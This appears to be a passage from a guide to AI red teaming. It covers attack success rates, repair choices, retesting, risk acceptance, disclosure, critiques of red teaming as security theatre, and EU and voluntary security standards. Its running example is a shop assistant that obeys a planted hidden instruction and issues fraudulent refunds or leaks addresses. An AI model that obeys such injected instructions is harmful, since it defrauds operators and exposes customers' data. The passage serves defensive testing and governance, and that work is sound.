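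Sorting by success rate would reverse this order. The refund attack costs the shop an average of €8.33 per attempt (0.17 × €49). The parcel attack costs an average of €4 (0.40 × 0.05 × €200) if the warehouse staff are as reliable as the shop thinks.

Putting a price on the leaked address would be guesswork. A single attempt rarely works, but an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For harm of this kind, it is better to agree before the test on the highest attack success rate the shop will accept, and to keep to that limit whatever the repair costs.

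### Choosing where to repair

The best repair is often to contain the attack rather than change the model. If the refund tool checks the warehouse's records before it pays, the attack fails regardless of what the assistant has read.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues group controls by what they protect: the underlying resources, the inputs an attacker can influence, the model's behaviour, or the operational objective itself. One finding may need several. To choose among specific repairs, the team can start from the cause of the harm:

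- *Permissions* are the first place to look when the harm is an action. The team can remove the action or attach conditions that ordinary software enforces.
- *The surrounding system* needs repair when the attack depends on an outdated library, unlimited attempts or a missing human check.
- *The data* need repair when particular records cause the problem, such as false user reports or a customer's email that the model has memorised. The team has to remove the records and retrain. An output filter would leave the email in the parameters, where anyone who stole the model file might recover it.
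- *The model* needs repair when its judgement is the product. No permission setting can make the image site's classifier recognise a disguised violent picture, so the site may have to accept the cost of adversarial training or a different architecture.

Every repair can also harm honest users. If the warehouse takes a week to record returns, the new check will delay legitimate refunds by a week. The shop should measure that delay along with the attack success rate.

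### Classes of weakness and their instances

Even after this repair, the assistant may obey planted instructions. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an AI weakness with no known fix as a *class*, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Conventional security already makes this distinction in two public lists. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes kinds of flaw, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifies individual flaws in particular products. Prompt injection is a class, and using a hidden line to trigger a refund is a specific vulnerability that the shop can fix.

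Sinha and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to direct internet traffic to one another, as an older example of an unfixable weakness. The protocol is inherently insecure but too widely used to replace. In such cases, engineers patch known exploits, make attacks harder to carry out and add layers of defence.

For the shop, this means closing the refund finding once the repair works but keeping prompt injection on its list of open risks, along with the controls that limit the damage. The distinction prevents a team from declaring prompt injection solved because one attack has stopped working. A team can also use it as an excuse not to fix what it can. Nobody knows how to make a language model ignore every planted instruction, but the shop can still make its refund tool check for a return before paying.

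### Retesting after a repair

Engineers who know the exact text of an attack may unintentionally repair only that text. A retest should therefore go beyond the original finding:

1. *Repeat the original attack* under the same conditions. Before the repair, 34 successes in 200 runs gave a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 23 percent. If all 200 new runs fail, the upper limit is 1.5 percent, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the improvement.
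2. *Write adaptive attacks against the repair.* If the refund tool now relies on warehouse records, a tester might send back an empty box.
3. *Look for the same weakness elsewhere*, for example in the tool that changes delivery addresses.
4. *Repeat the ordinary tasks* to find out what the repair has broken.

The original attack then becomes a *regression test*, which the team repeats whenever the system changes to check whether the old fault has returned. The image site should run its regression tests on every retrained classifier. The shop should run its own when its supplier replaces the language model or somebody edits the assistant's instructions.

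The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and testing its security again. It also requires organisations that plan to use a released model to rerun its evaluations themselves.

Regression tests become less informative if developers train the model on the attacks in them. The team can keep some attacks hidden from the developers, but should still commission new ones regularly. It should also repeat tests for rare but serious harms far more often than other tests. If the address leak returned at its old rate of 0.5 percent, 20 runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time.

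### Accepting risk and deciding on release

Some findings will still be open when the release date arrives. The team can release the system, restrict it, postpone the release or drop a function. People can easily overlook restriction when they argue about whether the whole system is ready. For example, the shop could release its assistant without the refund tool and add the tool after the retest.

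If the company accepts the risk from a finding, a named person should sign a record of the decision. The record should state the upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate, the controls that limit the damage, a date for review and the events that would reopen the question, such as a new model or a new tool. Using the upper limit instead of the measured rate prevents a small test from looking better than a large one. For example, if an attack fails in all 20 trials, the measured rate is zero but the upper limit is 14 percent.

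ETSI lets operators consider cost and their risk tolerance when choosing controls, and warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even with controls. But the person who accepts a risk often isn't the one who bears it. The shop's manager can accept the loss of €49, but a customer whose address leaks had no say in whether to take that risk. ETSI's standard partly addresses this by requiring developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell users.

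### Disclosure

If the weakness is in a rented model or a public library, other companies probably have it too. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder first reports a flaw privately to whoever can repair it, and the details become public after an agreed period. Sinha and colleagues expect unfixable weaknesses to need longer periods and more participants, especially when a model's parameters are public, because nobody can repair every downloaded copy.

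Keeping a vulnerability secret for longer also leaves users unable to protect themselves. When attackers already know about a class of attack, such as prompt injection, it makes sense to publish the attack route and the available defences early and withhold only the working attack text.

Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which a disclosure reached too few companies. Nasr and colleagues found a way to extract training data from a language model and reported it to OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw, which better coordination might have prevented. Sinha and colleagues also note that the usage policies of leading providers often give good-faith researchers no protection, so testers may hesitate to report what they find.

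Companies that build on a model also need security information. Appel (2025) reviewed the literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and found that the usual documents, such as model cards (short descriptions published with a model), often leave security out. Appel proposes adding a security section, which would help only if developers filled it in. In a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20 percent of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations.

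### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined cases of AI red teaming from industry and the research literature. They found that its purpose was often vague, and that the exercises differed in what the testers examined, what resources they had and which decisions followed. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every possible risk comes close to security theatre, which is protection that makes people feel safer without reducing the danger.

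Sinha and colleagues report two criticisms of research on bypassing models' safety rules. Critics say that it ignores whether a web search would turn up the same harmful content, and that it pursues slightly higher success rates instead of studying the resulting harm. A company could halve the success rate of these attacks without making anyone safer, for example if the same content is easy to find online.

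Feffer and colleagues consider red teaming a useful umbrella term and accept that companies may be doing it effectively behind closed doors. Outsiders cannot check whether they are. Three of them, Feffer, Sinha and Heidari, later helped write the paper that proposes merging AI red teaming with conventional red teaming, which amounts to a constructive reply to the earlier criticism. Explicit threat models, rules of engagement and shared duties to report and repair would make the purpose of a test much clearer, but they would not help if the company ignored the findings.

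In some cases a test clearly led to a repair, as with Microsoft's video-processing application, but a few published cases can't show how often red teaming leads to one.

The number of findings is a poor measure of success, because it can rise when the testers improve or when the system gets worse. Better evidence that a test reduced risk would include:

- *Changed decisions.* The company can list the permissions, designs and release dates that it changed because of the test. If no result could have delayed the release, the test had little influence on the decision.
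- *Lower success rates against adaptive attacks* written after the repairs.
- *Planted flaws.* Someone outside the test team can hide known weaknesses in a copy of the system and count how many the testers find. Finding seven of ten is encouraging, but the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.
- *Fewer incidents.* A simple before-and-after comparison is weak, because serious incidents are rare and attackers' interests change. A company with 100 similar products could randomise the order in which it tests them, then compare incidents in products it has tested with those still waiting.

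Few companies will do all of this. The first two kinds of evidence require little beyond good records and a proper retest, so it is reasonable to expect them from any company that cites red teaming as a reason to trust its product.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers many of the attacks that these tests simulate, but as of December 2026 it does not yet apply. It concerns *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes safety components of some regulated products and certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the duty as maintaining an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

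The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the technical measures under Article 15 of the EU AI Act have to suit the risks and circumstances. It says they should address data and model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws where appropriate. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't require a penetration test. But Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds they defined in advance.

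These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them:

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
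| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

The exemption for existing systems covers further units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A company might put off a thorough redesign after a bad test result, because the redesigned system would have to meet the full set of duties.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without a harmonised standard for cybersecurity, companies have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*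 (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The postponing regulation also repeats a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The rule doesn't cover Article 15's accuracy or robustness requirements.

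Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's data protection law also calls for regular testing of security measures that protect personal data, as appropriate to the risk. The second duty is more relevant to the electronics shop. Its fraud classifier would probably not count as high-risk, because Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection.

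### Voluntary standards and guidance

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is more specific about testing than Article 15 of the AI Act. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The page for the standard from EVS, the Estonian body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for it, which suggests that following the standard is voluntary and brings no presumption of compliance with the Act.

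To claim conformity with the standard, a company must follow the provisions worded with "shall", while those worded with "should" are recommendations. The standard requires security testing before release and a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but only recommends independent testers and a full retest after a major update. It sets no number of trials or acceptable success rate, so two conforming companies may have tested very differently.

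US guidance on secure AI development is also voluntary. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the European standard builds partly on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's NCSC published in 2023. The guidelines advise releasing a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming. In July 2024, NIST added an AI supplement to its Secure Software Development Framework that includes practices such as checking the integrity of training data before use.

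OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the most detailed of these documents for a team that wants a checklist. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters, from training data to monitoring. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI application, level 2 to systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 to settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems.

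Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3, for example, is to verify that an agent's identity credentials change on a defined schedule. A tester can check this in the system's settings and logs, but passing the check doesn't show that the agent resists a planted instruction. If the shop buys its next assistant from a supplier, it can list the requirements it wants in the contract by number and version, which would bind the supplier to them even though no law does.
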